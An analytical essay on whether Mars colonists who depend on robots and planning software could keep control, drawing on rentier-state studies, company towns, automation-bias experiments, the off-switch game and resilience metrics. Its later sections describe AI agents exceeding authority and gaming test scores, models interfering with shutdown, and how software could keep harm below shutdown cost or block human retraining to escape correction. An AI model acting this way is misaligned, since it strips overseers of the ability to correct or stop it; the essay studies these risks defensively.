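Governments funded by oil are the closest large-scale test of whether rulers become less accountable when they need less from their people. Political scientists call them rentier states, because they collect income from a resource instead of taxing their citizens' work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. He estimated that oil lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points on a ten-point democracy scale if the country was as dependent on it as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995.

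Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil governments can keep taxes low and buy support with public spending. They can also afford large security forces. Their citizens are less likely to move into the industrial and service jobs in which people learn to organise. The first explanation closely resembles the claim about robots and the tax base, and the problem described in the second becomes worse if the security forces are machines.

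In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the result. Kuwait and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, so comparing countries can't easily isolate oil's effect. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and tested whether each became more authoritarian as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such tendency, and in many of their calculations resource wealth went with more democracy.

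Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using the same data. They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, when foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised their oil industries and collected the money themselves. Andersen and Ross found that from about 1980, oil wealth did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

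The dispute is partly about statistical methods, and neither side is clearly right. But if Andersen and Ross are right, the effect depends on both the size of the income and who receives it. In that case, robots that produced 80% of a colony's necessities would strengthen a ruler who owned them much more than a ruler who had to buy their output from residents.

The findings are also more about how dictatorships survive than how democracies fall. Norway was a long-established democracy when it discovered oil in 1969, and it still is one. A colony might be similarly safe if its residents had governed themselves for decades before robots took over the work, but under Musk's plan the robots would arrive before the people.

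Oil states are an imperfect comparison because their rulers still need people. Saudi Arabia has to employ soldiers, engineers and many foreign workers, and its citizens don't depend on the oil company for air. The studies could therefore understate what would happen in a colony with robots, although a pattern across 113 countries is weak evidence of how 200 people in one building would get along.

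### Evidence from company towns

Company towns are closer to a colony in size. The best-known American example is Pullman, which George Pullman, a maker of railway sleeping cars, built south of Chicago in the 1880s. His company owned the factory, the houses and the shops. During the depression of 1893 and 1894, it cut wages by about a quarter but didn't lower the rents. A federal commission later found that those rents were 20 to 25% higher than rents for similar homes nearby.

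The workers went on strike in May 1894. They had powerful allies in the American Railway Union, whose members refused to handle trains with Pullman cars. About 250,000 workers in 27 states eventually joined, until federal troops helped break the strike in July. Four years later, the Supreme Court of Illinois ruled that the company had no right to own a town and ordered it to sell the houses.

In Emerson's terms, the railway workers formed a coalition with the people of Pullman. Together they could stop something the company and the government needed, but they still lost. A colony's residents would have no railway to stop, and few allies could withhold anything from robots on another planet. Sympathetic workers at the launch site might be an exception, as long as people still worked there. Waiting four years for a court, as in Pullman, would also be more dangerous for residents who depended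 on their landlord for air.

A single famous strike is weak evidence about the average company town. Price Fishback's *Soft Coal, Hard Choices* (1992) gives a more favourable picture of American coal towns between 1890 and 1930. He found that prices in company stores were often close to those in independent stores nearby. Mining companies had to compete for workers, who moved often between mines, so a company that raised its prices or rents had to offer higher wages or lose people.

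This suggests that owning a whole town does much less harm if people can leave it. Mining companies could still use their houses against strikers, and some evicted them. In West Virginia, evicted families spent the winter of 1912–13 in tents. Residents of a distant colony would have nowhere else to move and couldn't live in tents if evicted. They would depend on the colony's operator more than the miners depended on their companies, and an operator with good robots would need them less than the companies needed miners.

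### What space law says about the machines

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, sending an object into space or landing it on another world doesn't change who owns it. The country that registers the object also keeps jurisdiction over it and any personnel aboard. A robot that SpaceX sent to Mars would therefore still belong to SpaceX and, if registered in the United States, come under American law.

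Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. The appropriate government must authorise and continuously supervise those activities, so a company couldn't lawfully run a colony's robots without government oversight. A company also can't cancel the treaty through its customer contracts. In 2020, the terms of service of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, described Mars as a "free planet" over which no government on Earth had authority, but the American government would remain responsible for what SpaceX did there.

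Neither article gives the residents a say. They might come from a dozen countries and have no vote in the one that supervised their air plant. If they took control of the robots in an emergency, they might be taking somebody else's property, although a court could well excuse them if they did it to stay alive. The treaty also lets each government decide how closely to supervise, and a government that wanted its companies to reach Mars first might not supervise them closely.

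The legal position is less clear for robots that the colony built itself. Jurisdiction under Article VIII follows the registration of launched objects, and a robot made from Martian iron would not have been launched. Article VI would still cover the company's activities. But if the residents had supplied the materials and labour, they would have a fair claim to own the robot, whatever the terms of the software licence.

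### Shares and guaranteed incomes

People without jobs can still have economic power if they own things. If the residents of the example colony owned the robots in equal shares, each would have half a robot, which does 2,400 hours of work a year, more than a full-time worker does. On this view, the residents would lose their bargaining power as employees but gain more as owners. A guaranteed income from the robots' output would be a simpler version of the same idea.

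The best objection to the fear that a colony's dependence on robots will give their operator power is that residents could own shares in the operator. This could well work if the shares carried votes and the residents kept them, but neither is certain. Russia gave privatisation vouchers to nearly 150 million people from 1992, and many sold them quickly for cash, which helped a few buyers gain control of large companies. A colony could forbid residents to sell, but shares with little voting power would still leave the operator in charge. At SpaceX, for example, one man holds more than four-fifths of the votes.

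Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state gains leverage over people who live on its money instead of paying taxes to it. People on a guaranteed income would receive it only as long as the government was willing to pay it, and they would no longer pay the taxes that once let them put pressure on the government.

Alaska's yearly dividend to residents has turned out to depend on politics every year, even though the recipients can vote in free elections. The state has paid it to nearly every resident since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor, facing a large budget deficit, vetoed about half the money, so people received $1,022 each instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the constitution protected the fund's capital but didn't guarantee the dividend. The next governor won office promising to restore the full payment, but the legislature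 still didn't return to the old formula. Nobody in Alaska lost their freedom over the reduced payments.

If a company on Earth stopped the payments, the colony's residents could take it to court. A judge could freeze its accounts or fine it, and the supervising government could withdraw its launch licence. These penalties might be enough to make a firm with a large business on Earth pay. The residents would need reserves that lasted as long as the lawsuit, and a government willing to act against one of its own companies.

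None of this would stop a resident who had taken over the controls and owned nothing on Earth. He could leave every share certificate valid and ignore the shareholders' votes. To resist him, the other residents would have to be able to cut off the robots he controlled and survive without them.

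## Could the machines themselves end up in charge?

Software could end up making the colony's most important decisions even if no resident seized the robots' controls. The residents would then have no person in charge to argue with, or to act against while he slept. This could happen by delegation, if residents kept approving plans they could no longer check, even though the software did just what its designers intended. It could also happen through conflict, if the software pursued aims the residents didn't share and carried on when they told it to stop. Researchers know more about delegation because they can test how people respond to a machine that gives bad advice.

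### Approving plans that nobody can check

In the example colony, the decision software plans 480,000 hours of robot work a year. If the average job takes two hours, that makes about 660 jobs a day. Checking each job for five minutes would take 20,000 hours a year, the full-time work of ten people. The residents would probably ask instead for a daily summary that one person could approve in half an hour, which allows less than three seconds per job.

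Some of those jobs involve choices that a council would normally debate. Suppose a pump in the greenhouse and a heater in the school fail on the same morning, and only one repair robot is free. Software that ranks repairs by their effect on food production will send the robot to the greenhouse. Most residents might agree, but they never discussed it, and the same ranking will keep putting the school's repairs last for years. Residents may not have discussed the rules for rationing either. If the software restricts showers whenever the water reserve falls below 60 days' supply, that threshold affects daily life more than most council votes do, and perhaps nobody remembers who chose it.

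The residents could still overrule the software, and it would carry out their instructions. But anyone who wanted to change the order of repairs would also have to reschedule the rest of the day's jobs, and the software would be the only practical tool for doing that. After ten years of good harvests, the council would have sensible reasons to trust the software over a resident's hunch. In practice, the software would then control scheduling, rationing and repairs, although nobody had decided that it should.

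### How people treat wrong advice

Psychologists call the uncritical acceptance of a machine's advice *automation bias*. Some of the most relevant experiments used a simulated spacecraft life-support system. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch trained 56 engineering students to look after it. The system controlled the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity by itself until there was a fault, such as a blocked valve or a broken sensor. The student then had to find the cause and order the right repair.

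Fourteen students did this without help. The other 42 had an assistant program that diagnosed the fault. One version only gave the diagnosis, another also listed the steps to take, and the most automated version carried out those steps once the student agreed. The experimenters told the students that the assistant was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnosis before ordering a repair.

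The assistant diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and got the next one wrong. Of the 42 students who used it, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students without it identified the same fault correctly. The three versions of the assistant misled 36% to 50% of their users, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of 14.

Eleven of the 18 misled students had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but they spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the mistake. Manzey and his colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. This is a problem for a colony that hopes to stay in control by requiring a person to check every plan, because the records would show that the person had checked even if they had missed a mistake.

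The students also checked less thoroughly when checking was harder. For the simplest faults, they looked at 97.6% of the necessary information. For the most complex ones, which also required intervening in the system to test it, they completed 91.1% of the necessary steps. Those with the most automated assistant tended to skip the tests.

Still, the assistant made the students better at the job overall. With its help they correctly diagnosed nearly all of the first 18 faults, while the unaided group diagnosed about 91%. Including the fault that the assistant got wrong, students who had it averaged about 0.4 mistakes each, compared with about 1.7 for unaided students, so relying on it was reasonable. But people who rely on the same software tend to repeat its mistakes together, whereas unaided people make different mistakes at different times. If a colony's software misdiagnosed a fault in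 the air plant, every shift might approve the same wrong repair.

People become more careful after they have seen the machine fail. In a similar experiment with 88 students, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, found that 20.4% of those who had never seen the assistant err accepted a wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had already seen one mistake. Whether the assistant had been right 5 or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference.

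This caution seems rather specific, though. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience faults for which the alarm never sounded. Those people became more careful about the alarm but were no less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. A colony's residents might likewise learn to distrust the software's weather forecasts while still accepting all its reports about the water plant. Very reliable software would also give them few errors to learn from.

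The student experiments lasted hours, and their participants had recently learned to diagnose the faults by hand, which many colonists might never do. Professionals with years of practice do only somewhat better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions and deliberately made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the figures don't show how often a real system would mislead a doctor.

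Having the software explain its recommendations might not help much. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to check, and that explanations don't reliably reduce this deference. Sometimes they increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

One trial in ordinary clinical work is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors with and without a chatbot's help, and found no detectable sign that the assisted doctors had adopted its text. But a doctor can examine the patient herself, whereas residents would learn most of what they knew about a sealed air plant from sensors that the decision software read for them.

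People can also fail to act because the machine never prompted them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls this an omission error. In the colony, a corroded pipe might go uninspected because it never appears on the list of jobs. Residents who read the daily plan carefully could catch a bad repair in it, but they would have to know the plant well to notice that a job was missing.

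### A simulated Mars base

*Agent Mars* (Wang, 2026) simulates one way a larger base might divide authority. Its 93 agents, all played by ChatGPT, consist of 71 human roles and 22 equipment controllers, which run things like the airlock, the reactor and the rovers. The agents are arranged in seven layers. The top layer contains the commander, an operations director, a safety and ethics officer and a liaison with Earth. Below it are mission operations, health care, infrastructure, science, and data and AI, with the equipment at the bottom. Every controller has a named human operator and a backup.

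Wang tested how well this organisation coordinated its work in 13 scripted situations, such as a pressure leak, a dust storm and an outbreak of disease. He varied who led, how messages travelled and whether backups could take over, among other things, and ran each setting 20 times. Letting messages take approved shortcuts and giving leadership to the department most involved cut the computer time for planning a science trip from 61 seconds to 30, but made almost no difference in an emergency.

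Backups helped more. Letting a backup take over when the main operator was unavailable cut the average number of failures per run in the emergency from 0.70 to 0.25. Voting on decisions reduced failures in the emergency from 0.10 to 0.01 but raised them in daily operations from 0.05 to 0.30.

Nine departments have shortcuts, including life support, power, farming and maintenance, and all nine may write directly to the data and AI team. Only the geologists have a shortcut to anyone else. Direct contact with the data and AI team makes sense because it maintains the models that predict how the base's air, water and power will behave. But after a few years, the team might understand the base better than the commander does. In the simulation, the team consists of human engineers. A colony short of people might give many of their jobs to software, and the nine departments would then be reporting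 to the software first.

*Agent Mars* doesn't test whether people would lose control, since no people took part. Wang counts a failure when equipment has nobody to control it, when an agent breaks a safety rule, or when a required part of the final plan is missing. A run would score well even if all 93 agents quickly approved a foolish plan, as long as the plan was complete and broke no safety rule. Wang acknowledges that the simulation leaves out fatigue, excessive workload and negotiation between people and autonomous machines. The simulation is also generously staffed, with more than three human roles for each equipment controller. The example colony has two residents per robot, but at most about nine of them supervise the fleet.

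### The off-switch game

In all these cases the software would stop if somebody told it to. But a machine might have a reason to resist even if nobody had programmed it to value its own survival, because it can't finish a task after someone has switched it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines when a robot would choose not to disable its off switch.

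In the model, a robot is designed to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human is U, which the human knows. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Being switched off has a value of zero.

Suppose U is equally likely to be 10, −5 or −20. If the robot acts without asking, the average result is −5. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it waits, the human allows the action when U is 10 and stops it otherwise, so the average is 10/3, or 3.33. The robot does best by waiting, because the human's decision tells it something it didn't know. In general, its incentive to wait is

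E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is never negative if the human always chooses correctly, and that it is positive if the robot thinks U could be either good or bad.

The result depends on the robot's doubt and the human's competence. A robot that is certain of U learns nothing by waiting, and it loses something if the human might press the switch by mistake. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related conclusion, that when people make mistakes, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

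Even occasional mistakes by the residents can change the robot's calculation. Suppose the colony's software estimates a 90% chance that a plan is worth 10 to them and a 10% chance that it is worth −5. Acting without asking gives 8.5 on average, and asking a perfect judge, who would reject the plan if it were harmful, gives 9. If the residents judge a plan wrongly more than about one time in 19, asking gives less than 8.5, and the software can serve them better by acting without asking. Residents who had forgotten how the air plant worked could easily be wrong that often, so even software designed only to help them would have a reason to ignore them.

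Automation bias can lead residents to approve everything the software proposes. They then never block a good plan, so the software has no incentive to bypass them. But their approval gives no information about whether a plan is good, and the outcome is the same as if the software had acted without it.

### When switching off is expensive

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the switched-off outcome to zero as a baseline for measuring the other outcomes, not because every shutdown is harmless. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses the same baseline. For a household robot, zero naturally means an ordinary day without the robot. In a colony that can't live without its robots, the switched-off outcome could be a disaster. The original paper suggests adding a penalty to the robot for disabling the switch, but it doesn't consider a loss to the human from using the switch.

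The following extension adds that cost. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any of these papers. Suppose that shutdown costs the residents L, and that U is now the value of letting the machine continue, measured from an ordinary day. The residents switch it off only if continuing would be worse than shutdown, which means that U is below −L. Compared with a machine that nobody can stop, having the switch is worth

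E[max(0, −L − U)]

The table shows how much harm the switch prevents, minus the cost of shutdown, for the same three values of U.

| Value of letting the machine continue (illustration) | L = 0 | L = 15 | L = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| U = −5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| U = −20 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Average value of the switch | 8.33 | 1.67 | 0 |

The residents will tolerate any harm smaller than L, the loss they suffer by shutting the machine down. When L is zero, they stop the machine in both harmful cases. When L is 15, they tolerate the smaller harm, and stopping the larger one leaves them only 5 better off. When L is 25, they never use the switch, although it still works perfectly.

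The size of L depends on what the residents want to stop. In the example colony, if they shut down everything, they would spend five months on 80% rations while working 58-hour weeks, and people might die if the first harvest failed. Stopping only the decision software would cause much less hardship, as long as the robots still accepted single orders. The residents might therefore shut down the decision software over modest harm but tolerate a great deal of harm from the fleet.

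When a shutdown would harm the residents, the robot also has less incentive to keep its off switch, and that incentive was what made it safe. In the original game, a robot that the human leaves running can conclude that its action is good. If L is 15, it can conclude only that the action isn't worse than −15, so a robot that took the residents' patience for approval would be badly wrong. If L is 25, the robot knows in advance that nobody will use the switch, so even a perfectly well-meaning robot gains nothing by keeping it.

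Residents can end up keeping a harmful machine too long when the harm arrives gradually. Suppose the machine does 2 units of harm every year, and shutting it down would do 15 units once. After eight years the machine's harm adds up to 16, so residents who expect it to continue for decades should shut the machine down now. But if each year they compare only the next year's harm with the harm of a shutdown, they will always keep the machine running. Meanwhile, the harm of a shutdown may grow because fewer residents remember how to do the machine's work.

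Software with aims of its own could exploit this by keeping the harm it did just below L. It could also raise L by giving robots every job people might practise on. Software that aimed only to save the residents' time would assign jobs the same way, so the residents couldn't tell from the work schedule which kind they had.

Real residents wouldn't follow this formula closely. They would have to guess U and L, and might disagree about them. People also sometimes resist bad treatment even when doing so leaves them worse off, as strikers do. A colony of stubborn people might be harder to exploit than the formula suggests, though more of them might die in a shutdown.

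### AI agents that exceed their authority

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's software agents had joined an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

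Neither case involved a machine trying to govern anybody. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. But this behavior could still be dangerous in a colony, because an agent that breaks rules to get a better test score might also break them to meet a target for oxygen production.

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which some advanced language models, tested in simple settings, occasionally interfered with a shutdown mechanism when they hadn't finished their task.

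These findings apply only partly to robots. A software agent can try thousands of actions in the time a robot takes to cross a room. A disobedient robot also uses up its battery, leaves tracks and can get stuck behind a locked door. Robots in space can't yet repair much without people, so they would struggle to keep control of a habitat if its residents resisted.

The software that plans a colony's work is much closer to the agents in these reports. It acts through computers, which in a colony control the valves, so it could keep a valve shut against orders without a robot's help. Simple controllers that the planning software can't reprogram would limit that danger. Any prediction of how a colony's software would behave after decades of use is guesswork, because engineers might by then have solved the problem or built something much more capable with the same faults.

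### Would the machines use their position?

If the systems are obedient, they won't exploit the residents' dependence. This is a strong reply to the fear of conflict, and most robots today do stop when somebody presses the stop button. It doesn't answer the fear of delegation, which already assumes that the software is obedient. The residents may also have to fear the systems because they obey the operator.

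Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justified gave it a stronger reason to leave its off switch alone, but also made it less useful. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, and a colony's software chooses among hundreds of jobs every day. Buyers who mainly wanted to save working hours would be tempted to choose the more confident robot.

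Another reply is that the machines would need people too. Potapov expects early machine industry away from Earth to rely on imported precision components, specialised tools and replacement parts. In the lunar plan of Metzger and colleagues, the robots can't make their own computer chips until the sixth generation. Even software that cared only about its own survival would have a reason not to harm the residents, because it might lose its supplies.

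The residents would run out of food long before most of the robots wore out. Without the robots, the example colony's food would last 120 days. If shipments from Earth stopped and robots lasted ten years, the fleet would lose about three of its 100 robots in that time. A missing chip in the central computer could stop the machines sooner, but the machines could store spare chips, which take up far less room than food.

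This dependence also gives power to whoever sends the shipments, and that may not be the residents. A government on Earth could threaten to withhold processors if the colony's computer stopped following orders, but the residents would probably need parts from the same ship. The machines might also need the residents as mechanics, but only until robots got better at repairs.

Potapov mainly argues that an advanced AI might prefer independence to conflict. He starts from Saklakov's model, in which a machine runs some risk of shutdown each year and can remove that risk by confronting people, at some loss to itself. Potapov thinks a machine could instead cooperate while it still needs Earth's industry and gradually build its own elsewhere. An early fight would cut off the supplies the machine needed most. By the time it could do without them, people would have little power to shut it down, so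 it would no longer have that reason to fight.

To illustrate this with invented figures, suppose a machine gains 1 unit for each year it runs, values next year's gain at 95% of this year's, and runs a 5% risk of shutdown every year. Its expected total is 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.95), or about 10.3 units. If nobody could ever switch it off, the total would be 20, so it would give up as much as 9.7 units to end the risk by force. If the yearly risk were 1%, its expected total would be 16.8, and it would give up no more than 3.2 units.

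Potapov's argument is qualitative, and he offers no data. He doesn't claim that the machines would be kind, and he admits that people might not be able to make a convincing promise to keep cooperating. It would also be hard for a machine to prove that it wasn't waiting for a chance to take over.

The argument is more comforting for people on Earth than for colonists. Potapov's main example of a place where machines could build their own industry is Mars. He thinks people and machines might prefer different environments, but a Martian colony would put them together, and they might compete for ice and electricity. The residents could be useful to the machines in the early years, perhaps because Earth would keep sending ships as long as people lived there. Once the machines could make their own parts, they would have less reason to keep the residents' air plant running.

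Even the peaceful outcome would leave the residents without control, because the machine has a reason to fight until nobody can switch it off. Similarly, software with aims of its own can leave the residents of a locked-in colony in peace if they would never dare to switch it off. It might start to resist if they tried to regain their independence, because every mechanic they trained would make a shutdown more likely. It could do this without violence, and even without being noticed, for example by continually finding more urgent work for the trainees.

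## How could the dependence be measured?

The robots' share of essential work is easy to calculate from the work logs, but it doesn't show whether residents could stop the robots. In the example colony, where robots do 80% of the essential work, food would run out a month before residents could bring in a harvest by hand. A second colony of 200 people could have the same 80% share but store 200 days of food and be able to harvest by hand 100 days after stopping the robots. Its residents would still have 100 days of food at the first harvest.

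The share can also stay the same while the danger changes. If all the workers in the example colony learned to run the water plant and then went back to their usual jobs, the colony would be much safer, but robots would still do 80% of the work.

Companies make a similar mistake when they focus on the suppliers they spend most on. Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, calculated what Ford would lose if each of 4,534 supplier sites stopped working. A stoppage would have had no effect at 2,773 sites and a very large one at 408, and the loss was not correlated with how much Ford spent at the site. Ford's buyers had largely overlooked one cheap sensor whose absence could have held up many vehicles. A colony might likewise overlook a robot that works one hour a week calibrating the oxygen sensors.

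*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people's practical ability to reverse a delegation is what matters, not their nominal right to do so. Measuring that ability takes several numbers.

### Reserves and restoration times

The stock test gives an indicator for each essential service:

reserve ratio = usable reserve (days) / restoration time (days)

The ratio of a service's reserve time to its restoration time is above 1 when people could restore the service before the reserve ran out. The colony can work out the reserve time from its inventory. The restoration time is harder to find because it is usually an estimate for work that nobody in the colony has done.

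The ratio doesn't show how many days the residents have to spare. In the example colony, air and water have similar ratios, 3.3 (10/3) and 3.0 (60/20), but an unexpected eight-day delay would be fatal for the air supply and hardly matter for the water. The colony should therefore record the margin in days next to the ratio.

Averages can also mislead because, as Turyshev points out, the risk depends on how often a repair takes longer than the reserve lasts. Suppose the air plant fails once every ten years and the reserve lasts ten days. Repairs take three days on average, but one in 20 takes more than ten. The residents would then run out of air about once in 200 years, even though the reserve lasts 3.3 times as long as the average repair. To keep that risk to one in 10,000 a year, no more than one repair in 1,000 could take longer than ten days. A single cause, such as contamination, might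 also both spoil the reserve and slow the repair.

Parts fail at random, so the colony should measure its stock of spares by the probability that it will last. Turyshev considers 20 units that each fail once in 30 years on average, with no deliveries for five years. The colony should expect 3.3 failures, but it needs eight spares to be 99% sure of having enough. If a workshop could repair a failed unit in about five weeks, one spare would be enough. Neither figure allows for a defect that all 20 units share.

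### Manual capacity

The hours test gives another ratio:

manual ratio = manual capacity / survival work

Both are in hours a year, so the example colony's ratio is 360,000/300,000, or 1.2. To calculate the ratio, the colony needs to estimate the survival work and list which residents can do which jobs.

A ratio based on total working hours can hide a shortage in one trade. Suppose the survival work includes 6,000 hours a year of repairs to gas processors, and only one resident knows how to do them. Even if she worked 3,000 hours a year, she could do only half the repairs, so the ratio of available to required hours for that trade would be 0.5. The colony should calculate this ratio for each trade and focus most on the lowest.

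The ratio also falls as people forget, and nobody knows how fast that would happen in a colony. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, fitted a mathematical model to several published studies. When machines do all of a job, people's remaining skill H falls according to

dH/dt = −βH

where β is the rate of forgetting. Their fitted rate is 0.002 a month for airline pilots, which means losing about 2.4% of the remaining skill a year. For the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study it is 0.02 a week, or about 65% a year. If the example colony went two years without practice, the pilots' rate would leave its manual ratio at 1.14 and the doctors' rate would leave it at 0.15. The colony's assumed loss of a tenth a year gives 0.97.

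Those fitted rates are weak evidence, since each comes from a single observation. Park and colleagues also treat the share of pilots who failed a task as the share of skill that the average pilot had lost. The doctors' decline may have had a cause other than forgetting. The colony would have to measure its own rate by testing the same people again after a year or two.

### Supervision and command

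The share of human working time that goes into supervising robots is easy to record:

supervision share = supervision hours / all human working hours

In the example colony, supervising the robots takes 7.6% of residents' working hours if each robot needs half an hour of help a day, and 1.3% if it needs five minutes. It is hard to know which is better, because a high share uses up hours that residents need for other work, while a low one may mean that hardly anybody understands the fleet any more. Counting the supervisors also helps. If 30 residents share the 3,000 hours of supervision in the five-minute case, each spends about 100 hours a year with the robots. If two people do it all, the other 118 workers learn nothing from it.

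To measure how far a few operators control the robots, the colony could use the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure concentration in markets. Hirschman introduced an early version in his book on trade and national power. The index is the sum of the squares of the operators' shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose a company on Earth commands 80 of the example colony's robots, the residents' council commands 10 and a cooperative of growers commands the other 10. Then H is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.66. A single operator would give 1, and three equal operators would give 0.33. Squaring the shares gives large operators more weight, so control of the colony's robots is as concentrated as if there were about one and a half equal operators.

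Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 0.18 is highly concentrated. A colony would need at least six equal operators to get below that, which is a lot for 200 people. The colony would learn more from tracking its own index over time than from comparing itself with markets on Earth.

A colony can have a low index and still contain monopolies. If three operators have equal numbers of robots, but one runs the air plant, one the water plant and one the greenhouse, H is 0.33 and each operator can threaten everybody. The index is 1 for each service when calculated separately.

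The operators might also depend on one software supplier. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes this problem in British finance, where a company may use the same AI provider for several services. Each use can look minor, and the company sees how exposed it is only when it adds them up. A colony should therefore calculate the index for software and parts suppliers as well as for operators.

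### Products that need each other

The reserve ratios treat each service separately, but a colony uses up some of its products in making others. Input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, keeps track of this. Turyshev applies it to a settlement's industry with the condition

(I − A)x ≥ d

Here x lists how much of each product the colony makes in a year, and d lists how much it needs for everything other than production. The table A lists how much of each product the colony uses up in making one unit of each of the others. I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, so (I − A)x is total production minus what production uses up.

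A case with two products shows how this works. Suppose the example colony makes its own robots and spare parts. Building a robot takes 2 tonnes of parts, and making a tonne of parts wears out a tenth of a robot. Apart from this production, the colony needs 10 new robots and 20 tonnes of parts a year. If it makes r robots and p tonnes of parts, it needs

r − 0.1p ≥ 10

p − 2r ≥ 20

The smallest solution is 15 robots and 50 tonnes. Making the parts wears out 5 robots, and building the robots uses up 30 tonnes of parts, which leaves exactly what the colony needs. The result is very sensitive to wear:

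| Robots worn out per tonne of parts (illustration) | Robots to build a year | Parts to make a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 50 tonnes |
| 0.3 | 40 | 100 tonnes |
| 0.45 | 190 | 400 tonnes |
| 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible |

In the last row, making the two tonnes of parts for each new robot wears out one whole robot, so production consumes everything it makes. In general, the colony can meet its needs only if the spectral radius of A, a number calculated from the matrix, is below 1. For these two products, this means that 2 tonnes times the wear per tonne must be less than 1. The colony must also have enough electricity and machinery for the amounts in x.

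This calculation also shows why the share of goods made locally can mislead. Turyshev notes that a factory can make 99% of its products' mass locally and still depend completely on imports for the last 1%, such as electronics, seals, catalysts or pharmaceutical ingredients. Suppose each robot in the first row needs one imported controller that makes up 1% of its mass. With 45 controllers in store, the colony could build 15 robots a year for three years without deliveries. After that it could build none, even if it could still make the other 99% of each robot's mass. Turyshev would therefore report how long a settlement can last without imports instead of calling it self-sustaining.

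The method assumes fixed amounts of input for each product, and it can't show that a process exists for making computer chips on Mars. It also measures only independence from Earth. A colony that made every part of its robots would no longer need a supplier on Earth for them, but its residents might still be unable to live without the robots.

### Measures from supply chains and power grids

Simchi-Levi and colleagues use two measures that closely resemble the colony's reserve ratio. *Time to recover* is how long a supplier or factory needs to return to full operation after a disruption. *Time to survive* is the longest the company can go without that supplier before its performance suffers. In a colony, where lives rather than car sales are at stake, the usable reserve gives the time to survive and the restoration time is the time to recover.

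One supply-chain model removes each site in turn, for as long as that site would take to recover, and finds the response that would do the least damage, such as using stocks, switching suppliers or idling certain plants. Nobody has to estimate how likely a flood or a strike is, which is useful because people are bad at judging rare events. A colony could use the method without deciding whether a software fault or a dispute with the operator was more likely to stop its robots.

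Suppliers tended to give optimistic recovery times, so Ford calculated survival times first and questioned only the suppliers whose survival time was short. A colony's council could do the same. The estimate for water could be wrong by a factor of two without changing the result, but a similar error for air would use up three of the seven spare days. Food already fails, so it needs attention first.

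Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026) reports a successful use of these measures. In February 2020, Simchi-Levi and a colleague predicted that the pandemic's effect on supply chains would peak in mid-March, when factories in the United States and Europe would have to slow or close. News reports from that March matched the prediction. This is only one success, though, and it is reported by the university that now employs Simchi-Levi. The Ford model also assumes that managers find the best response, which hungry and frightened residents might not.

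Power grids use a stricter rule, the *(N−1) criterion*. According to the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*, after any loss that operators must plan for, the equipment still running must be able to cope without breaching safety limits. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* requires grid operators to check the effects of such losses at least once every 15 minutes.

A colony could go through its list of pumps, generators and robots in this way. The example colony would easily survive losing any one of its 100 robots. But if they all run the same software, that software belongs on the list as a single item. If the software failed, the whole fleet would stop and the colony would fail for lack of food.

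Turyshev's calculation shows how such a shared fault undermines a backup. If two independent units each fail once in ten years and take a week to repair, they will be down together about once in 2,600 years. If repairs take a day, that becomes about once in 18,000 years. Neither figure is much use if one software defect can disable both units.

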